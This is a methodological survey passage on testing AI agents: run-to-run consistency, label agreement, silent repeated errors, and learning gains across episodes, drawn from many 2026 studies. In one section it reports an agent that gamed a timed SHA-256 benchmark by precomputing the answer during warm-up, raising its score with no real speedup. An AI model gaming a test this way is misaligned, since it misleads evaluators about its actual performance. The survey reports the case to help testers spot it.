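To allow for several valid strategies, they also describe clustering the runs first and then measuring consistency within each cluster. However, they compared trajectories using only the names of the tools, so two calls to a personality-scoring tool counted as identical even though only one set the optional "scale" argument. Splitting runs into more clusters also tends to make each cluster look more consistent, so testers should report the number of clusters alongside the score.

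### A physics agent with many reasonable plans

Research tasks often have no single correct strategy. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI*, Kleidermacher, Windt and colleagues (2026) built an agent that analyses measurements of light-emitting defects in crystals. It writes a research plan, writes the software it needs and then runs the analysis. For two experiments, one with diamond and one with silicon carbide, the researchers generated the plan 30 times from the same instructions.

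A model then used a fixed vocabulary to list the physical models and analysis methods in each plan. The researchers measured the overlap between two lists A and B with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × number of shared items / (items in A + items in B)

If one plan proposes three physical models and another proposes the same three plus a fourth, their F1 score is 6/7, or 0.86, and their Jaccard similarity is 0.75. F1 scores tend to be higher than Jaccard similarities, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

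| Items compared | Diamond, Sonnet 4.6 | Diamond, Fable 5 | Silicon carbide, Sonnet 4.6 | Silicon carbide, Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical models | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Analysis methods | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Papers consulted | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Nearly all the plans for the diamond experiment considered one, two or three light sources. Across both experiments, nearly all the plans included a way to fit the data, estimate uncertainty and compare models, but the algorithms differed. A tester who required identical plans would count many reasonable choices as errors. The silicon carbide plans agreed more on physical models, perhaps partly because the instructions named several physical effects to consider.

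The researchers also ran the analysis 35 times from a single plan for each experiment. With Sonnet 4.6, the middle half of the results for every physical quantity spanned less than 1.8% of the median for diamond and less than 0.06% for silicon carbide. They conclude that most of the variation between runs comes from planning. However, testing whether the other 29 plans would have led to the same physical answer would require repeated analyses from several plans.

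Evidence from social science suggests that whether different methods lead to different conclusions depends on the task. Alizadeh and colleagues found that varied methods usually led to similar estimates and the same conclusion, with only 2 of 20 Claude Code runs and 3 of 20 Codex runs supporting the hypothesis. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran about 5,000 analyses of three datasets and found that defensible choices often led to opposite conclusions. They deliberately varied the model and the attitude the prompt asked it to adopt, so there were more reasons for their runs to differ.

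### Checking the labels

If two people label the same runs differently, a change in strategy may be only a change in labelling. The usual check is to have two coders work independently, without knowing which runs succeeded, and calculate Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each coder assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. In *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (2026), two coders sorted 137 passages of a model's writing into six activities. They agreed on 113, or 82.5%, and chance agreement was 22.2%, so kappa was 0.775. Of their 24 disagreements, 22 involved surveying (7), rule-making (11) or both (4). When disagreements cluster around a few labels like this, a tester should rewrite the definitions of those labels first.

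Kappa can be misleading when a strategy is rare. If two coders label 100 runs and each assigns the rare strategy to two runs, with no overlap, they agree on 96 runs. Yet kappa is −0.02, because chance agreement is also about 96%. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports this problem for its two rarest codes. Its coders practised on 40 passages and revised their rules before measuring agreement on a fresh sample. This is a good procedure for strategy labels too.

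High agreement can also come from steps taken before the comparison. In *Failure as a Process*, kappa was between 0.78 and 0.94, but both reviewers started from a model's draft, which may have drawn them towards the same labels. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.865 for strategies in mathematics solutions, but the researchers calculated it after matching up the different names its coders had used for some strategies. This kappa therefore doesn't fully show whether the coders would divide solutions into the same strategies on their own.

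When each judge creates its own groups, the judges have no common set of labels, so kappa doesn't apply directly. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two judges agree on which pairs of runs belong together. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. Yeo and colleagues obtained 0.72 when a second model regrouped their summaries. Both models read the same summaries, so this tests the grouping but not the summarising.

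Agreement between labellers usually falls as categories become finer. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), three models labelled the same agent trajectories. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.685 to 0.851 for broad kinds of action and was lower for finer ones. All three chose the same action and sub-action for 330 of 523 passages, or 63%.

The choice of categories can also change which agent looks more consistent. For example, the ten meeting runs of the agent described earlier split 7-2-1 among three strategies, while a second agent checked with Ben in six runs and asked everyone by message in four. Broader categories could merge the two strategies that start from the calendars. Finer categories could split the first agent's seven calendar-only runs into four that read the calendars directly and three that used a script.

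| Categories | First agent | Chance that two runs match | Second agent | Chance that two runs match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 9-1 | 0.80 | 6-4 | 0.47 |
| Original | 7-2-1 | 0.49 | 6-4 | 0.47 |
| Fine | 4-3-2-1 | 0.22 | 6-4 | 0.47 |

The first agent looks much more consistent when its runs are sorted into broad categories than when they are sorted into fine ones. A tester should therefore choose the categories before seeing the results, based on which differences matter to the agent's users, and report how the comparison changes with one broader and one finer set of categories.

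## Whether a consistent agent is a correct one

When testers can't grade an agent's work, they may take agreement between its runs as a sign that the answer is right. A reasonable argument for this is that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so runs that go wrong independently should rarely agree. Suppose an agent gives the right answer 60% of the time and each of four wrong answers 10% of the time. Three independent runs will all give the right answer 21.6% of the time and all give the same wrong answer 0.4% of the time. An answer shared by all three runs is therefore right 98% of the time.

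The argument fails if the agent misunderstands the task in the same way each time, because its mistakes are then not independent.

### Evidence from question answering

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions, for 8,000 runs in all. Each question came with ten paragraphs, only two of which were relevant. The agent could search for titles, read a text or give its final answer. Mehta counted the different sequences of actions in the ten runs of each question.

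| Model | Accuracy with at most two sequences | Accuracy with four or more | Questions in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 122 and 66 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 141 and 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 155 and 32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 61 and 104 |

All four models were much more accurate on questions where their runs were alike. *Skill Roulette* (2026) notes that Yagubyan found a similar link between tool sequences and correct results.

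Mehta also tried accepting an answer only when three runs agreed on it. For three models, this raised accuracy from 74–82% to about 88%, but left roughly 40–45% of questions unanswered. Gemini 3 Pro improved by only about one point. Taking the majority answer of three runs added at most two points for any model.

Early agreement between runs was much less informative. Agreement on the second step predicted a correct answer little better than guessing (AUC 0.49 to 0.60). This weakens Yagubyan's suggestion that a monitor could compare only the first two tool calls.

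Making an agent more consistent did not generally make it more accurate. Mehta lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0 on 20 of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 1.7 sequences per question to 1.0, and its accuracy was 85% at both settings. Gemini 3 Pro went from 2.2 to 1.0, and its accuracy stayed at 75%. The exception was GPT-4o, whose accuracy rose nine points at temperature 0 in a separate test.

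### The effect of task difficulty

Question difficulty alone could explain the link between consistency and accuracy. An agent finds the obvious route to the right answer every time on an easy question, but tries different routes on a hard one and often gets it wrong. A tester could then use agreement between runs to identify easy questions, but not to judge which of two answers to equally hard questions is more likely to be right.

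To check this, Mehta sorted the questions by the average accuracy of all four models. The table gives the accuracy on consistent questions minus the accuracy on inconsistent ones, in percentage points.

| Questions | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | +45.3 | +32.8 | +26.1 | +17.6 |
| 132 easy | +16.5 | +6.8 | −0.5 | +11.2 |
| 32 medium | +34.3 | +15.0 | +6.4 | +6.7 |
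| 36 hard | −4.2 | +8.9 | −5.8 | −5.6 |

For every model, the gap within each group is smaller than the overall gap, so difficulty accounts for much of the link. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty more finely, a clear link remained for Gemini 3 Pro, a weak one for GPT-5 and Llama, and none for Claude. The adjustment may overcorrect slightly, because each model's own answers make up a quarter of the difficulty score.

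On the hard questions, the gap reversed for three of the four models. Models answered hard questions consistently in 61 cases, and Mehta's scoring marked 52 of those answers wrong. About 30% of the 52 were scoring errors, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". The other 36 or so were real errors, so a consistent answer to a hard question was wrong about six times in ten. With a more lenient score based on shared words, the reversal disappeared and consistent answers were 9 to 16 points more accurate for every model.

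*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) shows that task difficulty can even reverse a finding. It covers 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on 500 tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%, but harder tasks also take more steps. Among runs of the same task, the successful ones were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, so a tester who treated length as a warning sign would often have flagged the better attempt.

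Their comparison uses one task but different agents, so it may partly show that stronger agents work for longer. A cleaner design compares runs of one model on one task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by dividing each model's answers to a science question into two groups by length of reasoning. Errors were less consistent in the longer group, but accuracy was about the same in both. They found a similar pattern when coding agents took more or fewer actions.

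### Agents that repeat a mistake

An agent can be consistent and still fail every time. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve code without changing what it does, one agent built on GPT-4.1 scored 0.0 for improvement in all five runs.

An agent is more dangerous when it repeatedly produces plausible work with the same fault. For *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) collected 1,750 runs on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In 1,000 of them, four models attempted each task five times under normal instructions. The other 750 tested extra instructions. Mehta calls a task a "silent semantic failure" when the agent submits a repair in all five runs and none passes the project's tests.

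| Model | Runs that submitted a repair | Runs that passed the tests | Tasks with silent failure | Share of failed runs from those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

One task concerned Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. When a user added a certain kind of array to a table, the library silently converted it to another type. The correct fix was to remove the conversion, but in all five runs Claude kept it and added a warning. GPT-5 made the same mistake in about seven steps per run, compared with Claude's 30 to 50. Anyone who checked only that the runs finished and agreed would have missed the mistake.

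Mehta argues that silent failures generally come from a repeated misreading, because the failed repairs for a task resemble each other. Their average textual overlap was between 0.18 and 0.39, depending on the model, compared with 0.01 for repairs of unrelated tasks. Unrelated tasks are a weak comparison, since any two repairs of the same fault are likely to edit the same code. The similarity is consistent with a repeated misreading but doesn't establish one for every task.

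Hägele and colleagues offer a way to separate repeated errors from scattered ones:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is how far individual answers spread around their average. Suppose a question has four options and A is right. One agent always chooses B, and another chooses B, C and D equally often. If testers code each answer as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, both agents have a squared error of 2. All of the first agent's error comes from bias, while the second's is 1.33 from bias and 0.67 from variance. Both agents fail every time, so pass-or-fail grades don't show this difference. Testers should therefore save the wrong answers as well as the grades.

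Whether consistency goes with correctness also depends on what the tester compares. In Mehta's coding study, Claude varied least in its number of steps and solved the most tasks, but its repairs were the least alike. Mehtiyev and Assunção found agents with equally steady habits but very different success rates. One agent, using Claude 3 Opus, began editing immediately, however complex the task, and solved 15% of tasks. Another, using Claude 4 Sonnet, regularly spent more than nine steps gathering information first and solved 70%.

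### Why more runs don't reveal a shared misunderstanding

Every run starts with the same model, instructions and task description, so a misleading description can lead the agent to the same wrong interpretation in every run.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It always gets 70 right and misreads 10, giving the same wrong answer each time. On the other 20, it is right half the time and its wrong answers never match. A single run averages 80% accuracy. If the tester accepts only answers on which three runs agree, an average of 72.5 right answers and 10 wrong ones remain, so accuracy among accepted answers rises to about 88%. Requiring ten runs to agree doesn't help further, because the wrong answers on the 10 misread tasks still agree. The numbers are invented, but the same pattern may explain why accepting only unanimous answers helped Mehta's question-answering agents up to a point.

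A second model might have exposed the error in 16 of the coding study's tasks, which produced silent failure in only one of the four models. But seven tasks produced silent failure in at least three models, and eight tasks went unsolved in every run of every model.

Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks that all 19 agents failed, even though each needed only a small repair. In one, the charting library Matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution each time a user saved and reloaded it on certain screens. The correct repair saves the original resolution, but the best agent tried to stop the library from doubling the resolution for display. In all 12 tasks, the best agents found the right file, but in 10 they misjudged which part of the program should change or how far the repair should go.

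Mehta also asked agents to explain their understanding of the fault before editing. GPT-5's success rate went from 44.4% to 46.0% and Claude's from 65.2% to 64.8%. When Mehta asked GPT-5 to write a failing test first, its success rate was 44.0%, though silent failures fell from 19 tasks to 16. An agent that misreads the task can repeat the misreading in its test.

The check therefore has to come from outside the agent, for example from a test the agent didn't write, a written rule, or a person who knows what the work is for. In *DFAH-Bench* (2026), Khatchadourian found that some of the banking agents' repeated decisions about whether to permit an action conflicted with the rules of the test.

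### The case for varied strategies

If someone can check the results, an agent that varies between runs has more chances to produce a good one. In Mehta's coding study, taking the best of three runs (pass@3) raised Claude's success rate from 65% to 74% and GPT-5's from 44% to 58%. GPT-5 solved 31 of the 50 tasks at least once. It failed silently on the other 19 every time, so more retries might not have helped.

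The question-answering study provides weaker evidence because the standard for being correct differed between consistent and inconsistent cases. On hard questions, models took four or more different paths in 69 cases, and at least one run was right in 27 of them. Only 9 of the 61 consistent cases counted as correct, but in those cases the majority answer had to be right.

Some tasks also have several good methods. *Beyond Accuracy*, the May 2026 study of strategies in mathematics, includes a problem about a child who has two red, three blue and four green cubes and builds towers eight cubes high. One method counts the towers that leave out a red, a blue or a green cube and adds them (280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260). Another uses the fact that each tower matches exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, with the unused cube on top, and calculates 9!/(2! × 3! × 4!), which is also 1,260. When two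 methods agree, an arithmetic slip is less likely than when one method gives the same answer twice, though a misreading of the problem could still affect both methods.

The study used 80 competition problems, for which people had published 217 distinct strategies. Four models solved 95% to 100% of the problems when asked for one solution. When asked for several, each model produced between 110 and 184 distinct valid strategies. Together, the models found 50 strategies that were not in the human collection. High accuracy doesn't mean a model can find many approaches, so the two need to be measured separately. The comparison with people is uneven, though, because the human collection pools many solvers and each model answered each request only once.

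Repeating the request on 20 of the problems raised the number of distinct strategies from 144 to 167 and then to 177, so each repeat added fewer. Asking for several solutions can also lower the success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 95% of the problems when asked for one solution but 86% when asked for several, even though one correct strategy was enough for a problem to count as solved.

### Smaller models are often as consistent

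Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which suggests that consistency is not a reliable sign of ability. Larger models generally did better on safety, resistance to disturbances and the accuracy of their confidence estimates. Smaller models have fewer ways to solve a task, and they may also fail more consistently. Some models in the study became more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they failed them every time.

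*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports results on 50 invented compliance cases. Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters, repeated its decision in all eight runs of every case, while Claude Opus 4 repeated its decision in all three runs of only 72% of the cases. Fewer runs should have made agreement easier for Claude. An agent that makes its usual decision 90% of the time and one other decision 10% of the time agrees with itself across three runs 73% of the time, but across eight runs only 43% of the time. However, Qwen ran at temperature 0 and Claude at its default temperature. The test software also recorded "investigate" whenever it couldn't read a decision, which may have created false agreement. The study doesn't report which model was right more often.

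Hägele and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. A model can become less consistent when it starts to solve hard questions, so consistency is a poor reason to choose a smaller model over a larger one unless their success rates are similar.

### Audits and unattended work

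The case for variety depends on someone being able to choose among the results. An unattended agent's output takes effect immediately, so its users need repeatable results. Repeatable steps also make it easier to see what changed after a developer edits a prompt or replaces a tool.

Auditors need to compare an agent's tool calls as well as its decisions. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 invented financial cases. Each model's decisions agreed across runs 94% to 95% of the time, but its full sequences of tool calls, including arguments and results, agreed only 45% to 52% of the time. In one case, Claude used the same four tools in the same order in every run and always passed the case to a person. But in one run it searched for past repairs with a different term and missed a record of 50 earlier cases that the other two runs found.

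Records from repeated runs can match even when they are incomplete. Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from each of 48 records, and agreement between runs remained perfect. An auditor therefore needs to confirm that the records are complete before comparing runs.

Developers can often have both variety and repeatability. They can let an agent try different methods in a test environment, check the results independently, and then make the best method the fixed procedure for unattended work.

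### What to conclude from a test

If some runs of a task succeed and others fail, the tester should first compare each strategy's success rate. A strategy that succeeds much more often may be worth making standard, after a test on fresh runs. The table covers tasks whose results are all right, all wrong or unknown.

| Strategy | Results | Conclusion | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Right | The method works on this task under these conditions | Test it under changed conditions before relying on it |
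| Stable | Wrong | The agent probably repeats a misunderstanding or lacks an ability | Read the runs to find the common error; don't just add more runs |
| Stable | Unknown | The agent is predictable, but it may be repeating a mistake | Check a sample of results with an independent test or an expert |
| Unstable | Right | Several methods work, or the agent adapts to what it observes | Accept the variety unless cost, safety or an audit requires one procedure |
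| Unstable | Wrong | The agent hasn't found a working method | Look for missing information or tools, or try another model |
| Unstable | Unknown | The task is probably hard for this agent, so errors are more likely | Have a person review the results before anyone acts on them |

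## Measuring improvement over repeated attempts

The tests described so far wipe the agent's memory before every run, so they can't show whether the agent improves with practice. To measure improvement, a tester lets the agent keep its experience from one attempt to the next and compares its later scores with its earlier ones.

### Designing the series

Suppose in a new version of the meeting task, Chloe declines every meeting that starts on the hour and never says why. Each trial has five episodes, each a new request with different calendars but the same hidden rule. An agent that learns from Chloe's refusals should soon propose times like 10:30 before times like 10:00. The tester runs several trials because the agent may find the rule by luck in any one of them.

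The test must use rules the model does not know from training, because otherwise a better score could come from prior knowledge rather than from learning across attempts. For Learn2Play Bench, Li and colleagues wrote games whose rules are new or contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work does not.

Prior knowledge can also hinder learning. Pareto AI's *Introducing LEAPBench* describes 45 biology tasks in which a model proposes an experimental design, receives a score and tries again, up to 30 times. Models did worse more often than better when the quantities had their real names instead of neutral labels. They tended to propose the settings most common in published studies, even when the feedback favoured others.

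The control condition uses the same episodes in the same order, but the tester wipes the agent's memory after each one. If scores still rise, the cause can't be learning between episodes. The later episodes may be easier, or the agent may have been lucky. Subtracting the control removes any change in difficulty that affects both conditions equally:

gain due to memory = gain with memory − gain with memory wiped

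Testers usually average the scores from several trials, which can make sudden learning look gradual. If an agent's score jumps from 0 to 100 in episode 2 of one trial, episode 3 of another and episode 4 of a third, the average scores for the first five episodes are 0, 33, 67, 100 and 100, although no trial improved gradually. Plotting each trial separately avoids this.

### Gain, slope, area and regret

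Learning gain is the average of the last k scores minus the average of the first k. Li and colleagues set k to 2 for a series of five episodes and to 3 for a series of ten. For the scores 20, 30, 50, 55 and 60, the gain is 57.5 − 25, or 32.5.

Learning slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits all the scores:

slope = Σ (t − t̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / Σ (t − t̄)²

where yₜ is the score in episode t, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages of the episode numbers and the scores. With five episodes, t − t̄ runs from −2 to 2, so the slope here is (−2 × 20 − 30 + 55 + 2 × 60)/10, or 10.5 points per episode. Slopes are only comparable between series of the same length. A steady climb from 20 to 60 has a slope of 10 over five episodes but 4.4 over ten.

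The area under the learning curve is the sum of the scores, or equivalently the average score times the number of episodes. Cumulative regret is the total reward the agent lost by not following the best policy:

regret = Σ (best policy's score in episode t − agent's score in episode t)

The best policy here is one that uses the hidden rules from the start. The table assumes that it scores 100 in every episode.

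| Scores | Gain | Slope | Area | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 50, 55, 60 | 32.5 | 10.5 | 215 | 285 |
| 80, 85, 90, 90, 90 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 435 | 65 |
| 20, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 20.0 | 8.0 | 260 | 240 |

The agent in the last row learned faster than the one in the first row. Both started at 20, but the last-row agent reached 60 after one episode, while the first-row agent took four. The faster agent still has the lower gain and slope, because its second score, 60, counts as an early score. Area and regret rank the two agents correctly. An agent that worked out the rule during its first episode might show no gain.

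When the best policy scores the same in every episode, area and regret give the same information. In the table, for example, regret is 500 minus the area. The two measures differ when some episodes are harder than others. If the calendars in one episode allow at most 70 points instead of 100, a score of 50 adds 20 to the regret rather than 50.

Ranking models by the area under the curve of their best score so far can produce a different winner from ranking them by their best score at the end. On the LEAPBench biology tasks, the two rankings had different winners on 53% of tasks. On many of these tasks, the two winners' final scores were within 1% of each other, but the winner by area reached its best design after a median of 7 attempts, compared with 15 for the winner by final score.

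### Ceiling effects

The agent that starts at 80 and 85 can't gain more than 17.5 points, however well it learns, because its scores can't exceed 100. The agent that starts at 20 and 30 could gain 75. Dividing each gain by the room for improvement puts the two on a similar footing:

share of the gap closed = gain / (highest possible score − average early score)

The first agent closed 32.5/75 of its gap and the second closed 7.5/17.5, both about 43%. The first agent's raw gain was more than four times the second's, mostly because it started with a larger gap.

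This correction is less reliable near the maximum score. An agent that goes from 98 to 99 out of 100 has closed half its remaining gap, but a one-point change could easily be luck. The tester also needs to know the highest possible score. Li and colleagues could establish it exactly for 14 of their 20 games. They had only a partial proof for two games and used an estimate for the other four. Three of those four have triple weight in the results, so the estimated games make up a third of the total weight.

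It is safer to choose tasks on which the agents start with similar scores and have plenty of room to improve. Tasks that are too hard also hide learning, because an agent that always scores 0 shows no gain even if it is narrowing down the rule.

### Eleven models on 20 unfamiliar games

Learn2Play Bench follows this design, with three trials per game. An agent receives a goal and a list of possible actions, and must work out the rules from the game's text responses. The same actions always have the same results. Fifteen games ran for five episodes each, and the other five, which were the hardest, ran for ten. Each of the hardest games counted three times as much, so each group made up half the total score. Li and colleagues expressed scores as a percentage of each game's reference score. All eleven models ran in OpenCode, a scaffold that lets an agent write code and save files.

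| Model | Average of the best scores | Average score | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | 19.8 | 5.37 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | 17.1 | 4.24 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 | 10.7 | 2.47 |
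| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 | 3.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | 15.7 | 3.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 38.2 | 14.7 | 3.66 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |

Qwen 3.8 Max improved more than the higher-scoring Claude Opus 5.5, but this may be a ceiling effect. If early and late scores lie equally far from the overall average, Opus 5.5 started at about 49.5 and closed about 46% of the gap to the ceiling, while Qwen started at about 38.5 and closed about 41%. These estimates are rough because the ceiling differs from game to game. The trials also varied enough that the 2.2-point difference in gain could be chance.

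The scaffold made a larger difference, and each model did better in the one from its own developer. Claude Opus 5 gained 27.1 points in Claude Code, compared with 21.3 in OpenCode. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 22.2 points in Codex, compared with 14.5 in OpenCode, and its average score rose from 41.1 to 54.8.

Half of the games change their characters, objects or layouts between episodes but keep the underlying rule, so an agent can't do well by repeating its earlier actions. To measure the effect of these changes, Li and colleagues compared ten episodes of a changing game with ten episodes of one fixed version. Claude Sonnet 5's slope fell from 4.90 in the fixed version to 2.23 in the changing one, while Claude Opus 5's fell only from 4.10 to 3.51.

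The logs suggest a reason. In a game about pleasing a series of bosses, Opus 5 had learned which objects on a boss's desk go with which preferences. In the tenth episode, it used this to choose actions for new bosses and scored 137, the highest possible. Sonnet 5 tested each boss's preferences from scratch and scored 67 in the same episode. (A test in which the rule itself changes needs a different design.)

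In other logs, agents stopped learning too early. In GemForge, a game about combining ingredients into gems, an Opus 5 agent decided after several failed attempts that higher-value gems were impossible to make, and kept repeating a plan that scored 426 out of a possible 791. In a game about assigning guests to haunted rooms, another Opus 5 agent correctly stated the rules it needed but did not yet use them to plan. It filled the rooms greedily, so no safe room remained for the last guest.

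### What the wiped-memory control reveals

Li and colleagues also tested five ways of carrying experience between episodes, plus a control that kept nothing, using three models and a simpler scaffold. The table gives the learning gains.

| What the agent keeps | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full records of earlier episodes | 16.9 | 11.4 | 5.9 | 11.4 |
| Short lessons after each episode (Reflexion) | 14.8 | 11.6 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
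| A bank of reasoning lessons (ReasoningBank) | 8.3 | 12.3 | −0.4 | 6.7 |
| A prompt and program revised after each episode (EvoTest) | 1.8 | 9.4 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| Procedures taken from successful episodes (AWM) | 4.8 | 0.7 | −2.9 | 0.8 |
| Nothing (control) | 0.3 | −5.1 | −0.1 | −1.6 |

An agent without memory can't learn between episodes, so its true gain should be about zero unless the episodes change in difficulty. The control gains of +0.3 and −5.1 roughly show how far a measured gain can be from zero without any learning. On this evidence, EvoTest's gain of 1.8 points with Kimi K3 is too small to count as learning, and even a five-point gain would need more trials to support it.

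The 5.1-point drop is larger than chance would usually produce, since the standard error over three trials is about 1.6 points. The drop was 6.3 points in the games that change between episodes, where later episodes may have been harder for Opus 5. In the games that repeat exactly, the drop was 4.0 points, which is within the range of chance.

Subtracting the control also changes the comparison between models. With full records, Kimi K3 appears to learn much more than Opus 5, gaining 16.9 points compared with 11.4. After subtraction, their gains are almost equal, at 16.6 and 16.5 points respectively.

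The control also shows why testers shouldn't use an agent's best score as evidence of learning. With its memory wiped, Kimi K3 averaged 31.9 points per episode, but the best score in each series averaged 54.7. Each extra attempt gave it another chance to score high, and the best score so far can never fall.

A positive gain doesn't prove that memory made the agent better overall. In OpenCode, GPT-5 Mini gained 9.2 points but averaged 22.3. In the simpler scaffold, with its memory wiped, it gained nothing but averaged 30.5. Some of its improvement in OpenCode may have been recovery from a poor start.

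### Full records or short lessons

Full records gave the largest average gain, although two kinds of lessons did slightly better with Claude Opus 5. Li and colleagues suggest that a summary can turn a weak conclusion into a firm rule, while full records keep the evidence that would let the agent revise it. In one GemForge trial, an agent using EvoTest combined jade with opal and got worthless slag. A later version of its prompt included a rule against combining gems of that level or the next, which ruled out combinations the agent had not tried. The agent's scores were 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83. Li and colleagues note that this case doesn't establish the cause of the overall difference.

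Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, found the opposite when agents moved to a different task. Their agents spent several hours improving programs, models and computing systems. On a new task, all three models in the comparison did better with a list of lessons from an earlier task than with access to that task's full files. The two results are compatible because details from earlier episodes are often useful when the same rules return, but most are irrelevant when the task changes, and a summary can leave them out.

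Lessons can also raise scores without making the work better. In one task from that study, an agent had to speed up the calculation of SHA-256, a digital fingerprint of a file. Using a trick it had recorded in an earlier task, Gemini 3.1 Pro calculated the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test. Its best score rose by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the calculation was no faster. Testers should read the logs before attributing a sudden gain to learning.

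### Comparing agents with people

Li and colleagues recruited 21 to 30 college students for each game. They report that the top human players reached a higher average peak than any agent, 84.3 against 81.8 for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. However, they selected the top player separately for each game by peak score, which favours people who were skilled or lucky in that game. Each agent had only three trials per game, and its peak was averaged over all three.

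The average participant had a peak of 43.6, an average score of 31.2 and a gain of 10.4. Ten of the eleven models in OpenCode did better on each of these measures. A fair comparison would use either all participants and all trials, or the best result from the same number of participants and trials on each side.

Selection also affects the finding that people recover better from setbacks. After a drop in score, the top three players set a new personal best in the next episode 33% of the time (13 of 39 cases), compared with 22% for agents (52 of 238). Choosing players by their peak scores favours those who set new records. The agents' figure also includes the control, which couldn't remember the setback.

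### Learning during one long task

Some tests measure improvement within a single long run. ByteDance Seed (2026), in *EdgeBench*, gave agents 12 hours for each of 134 tasks, such as analysing scientific data, writing software and proving theorems. An agent could test its work as often as it liked and submit it for a score from hidden tests. The researchers plotted the best score so far and averaged the curves over all tasks. For each of the five models, the average closely followed the formula

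S(t) = S_max / [1 + (t_mid / t)^β]

where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the curve reaches half of it, and β controls how steep the rise is. With a ceiling of 60, a midpoint of two hours and β = 1, the score would be 20 after one hour, 30 after two and 51 after twelve. Curves for single tasks often had long plateaus and sudden jumps, so the formula is a poor guide to one agent's progress on one task.

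An agent's best score can rise over repeated attempts through luck alone, so a test of improvement needs to control for this. On 17 tasks, ByteDance Seed compared one continuous 12-hour run of Claude Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour runs. The continuous run scored 43.0, and the best of the separate runs scored 36.1. The 6.9-point difference includes more than learning, because each new run also had to redo work the previous one had finished.

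Li, Yang and colleagues tested whether an agent's memory of its earlier work helps it improve, apart from the solution it has already built. Near the midpoint of a run, they kept the agent's current solution but erased its conversation, notes and code comments. They then compared the next version it produced with the next version from the original run, which still had its memory. Over 32 tasks, memory raised the average score of six of the seven models, by between 0.036 (Claude Opus 4.7) and 0.145 (LongCat-2.0) on a scale from 0 to 1. Memory helped Kimi K2.7 Code on 17 tasks and hurt it on 10, but its average was 0.013 lower with memory because a few unfinished versions scored zero. Weaker models generally benefited more, perhaps because they relied more on their notes or had more room to improve.

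ByteDance Seed also compared models from different dates. To limit the effect of prior knowledge, it chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about 7 points on average, and measured how much each model improved in two hours. This gain grew about eightfold from September 2025 to April 2026, and the fitted trend doubled roughly every three months. But the gain doesn't only reflect learning from feedback, because a model that writes good code quickly will also improve a lot in two hours, even if it would have written the same code without the feedback.

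### Learning across related tasks

An agent can also learn something on one task that helps with the next. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences of short text games that share a hidden pattern. In one sequence, the agent has to guess a number between 1 and 1,000, but the number is always 137 or 793. In the paper's example, the agent takes nine guesses in the first game, narrowing the range each time. By the tenth game, it has noticed the pattern and needs only one guess.

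Mittal and colleagues measure the total reward over the sequence and the reward on the last task minus the reward on the first. The second measure is noisy because it depends on only two tasks. If all scores vary equally and independently, its random error is about 40% larger than that of the average of two late scores minus the average of two early ones.

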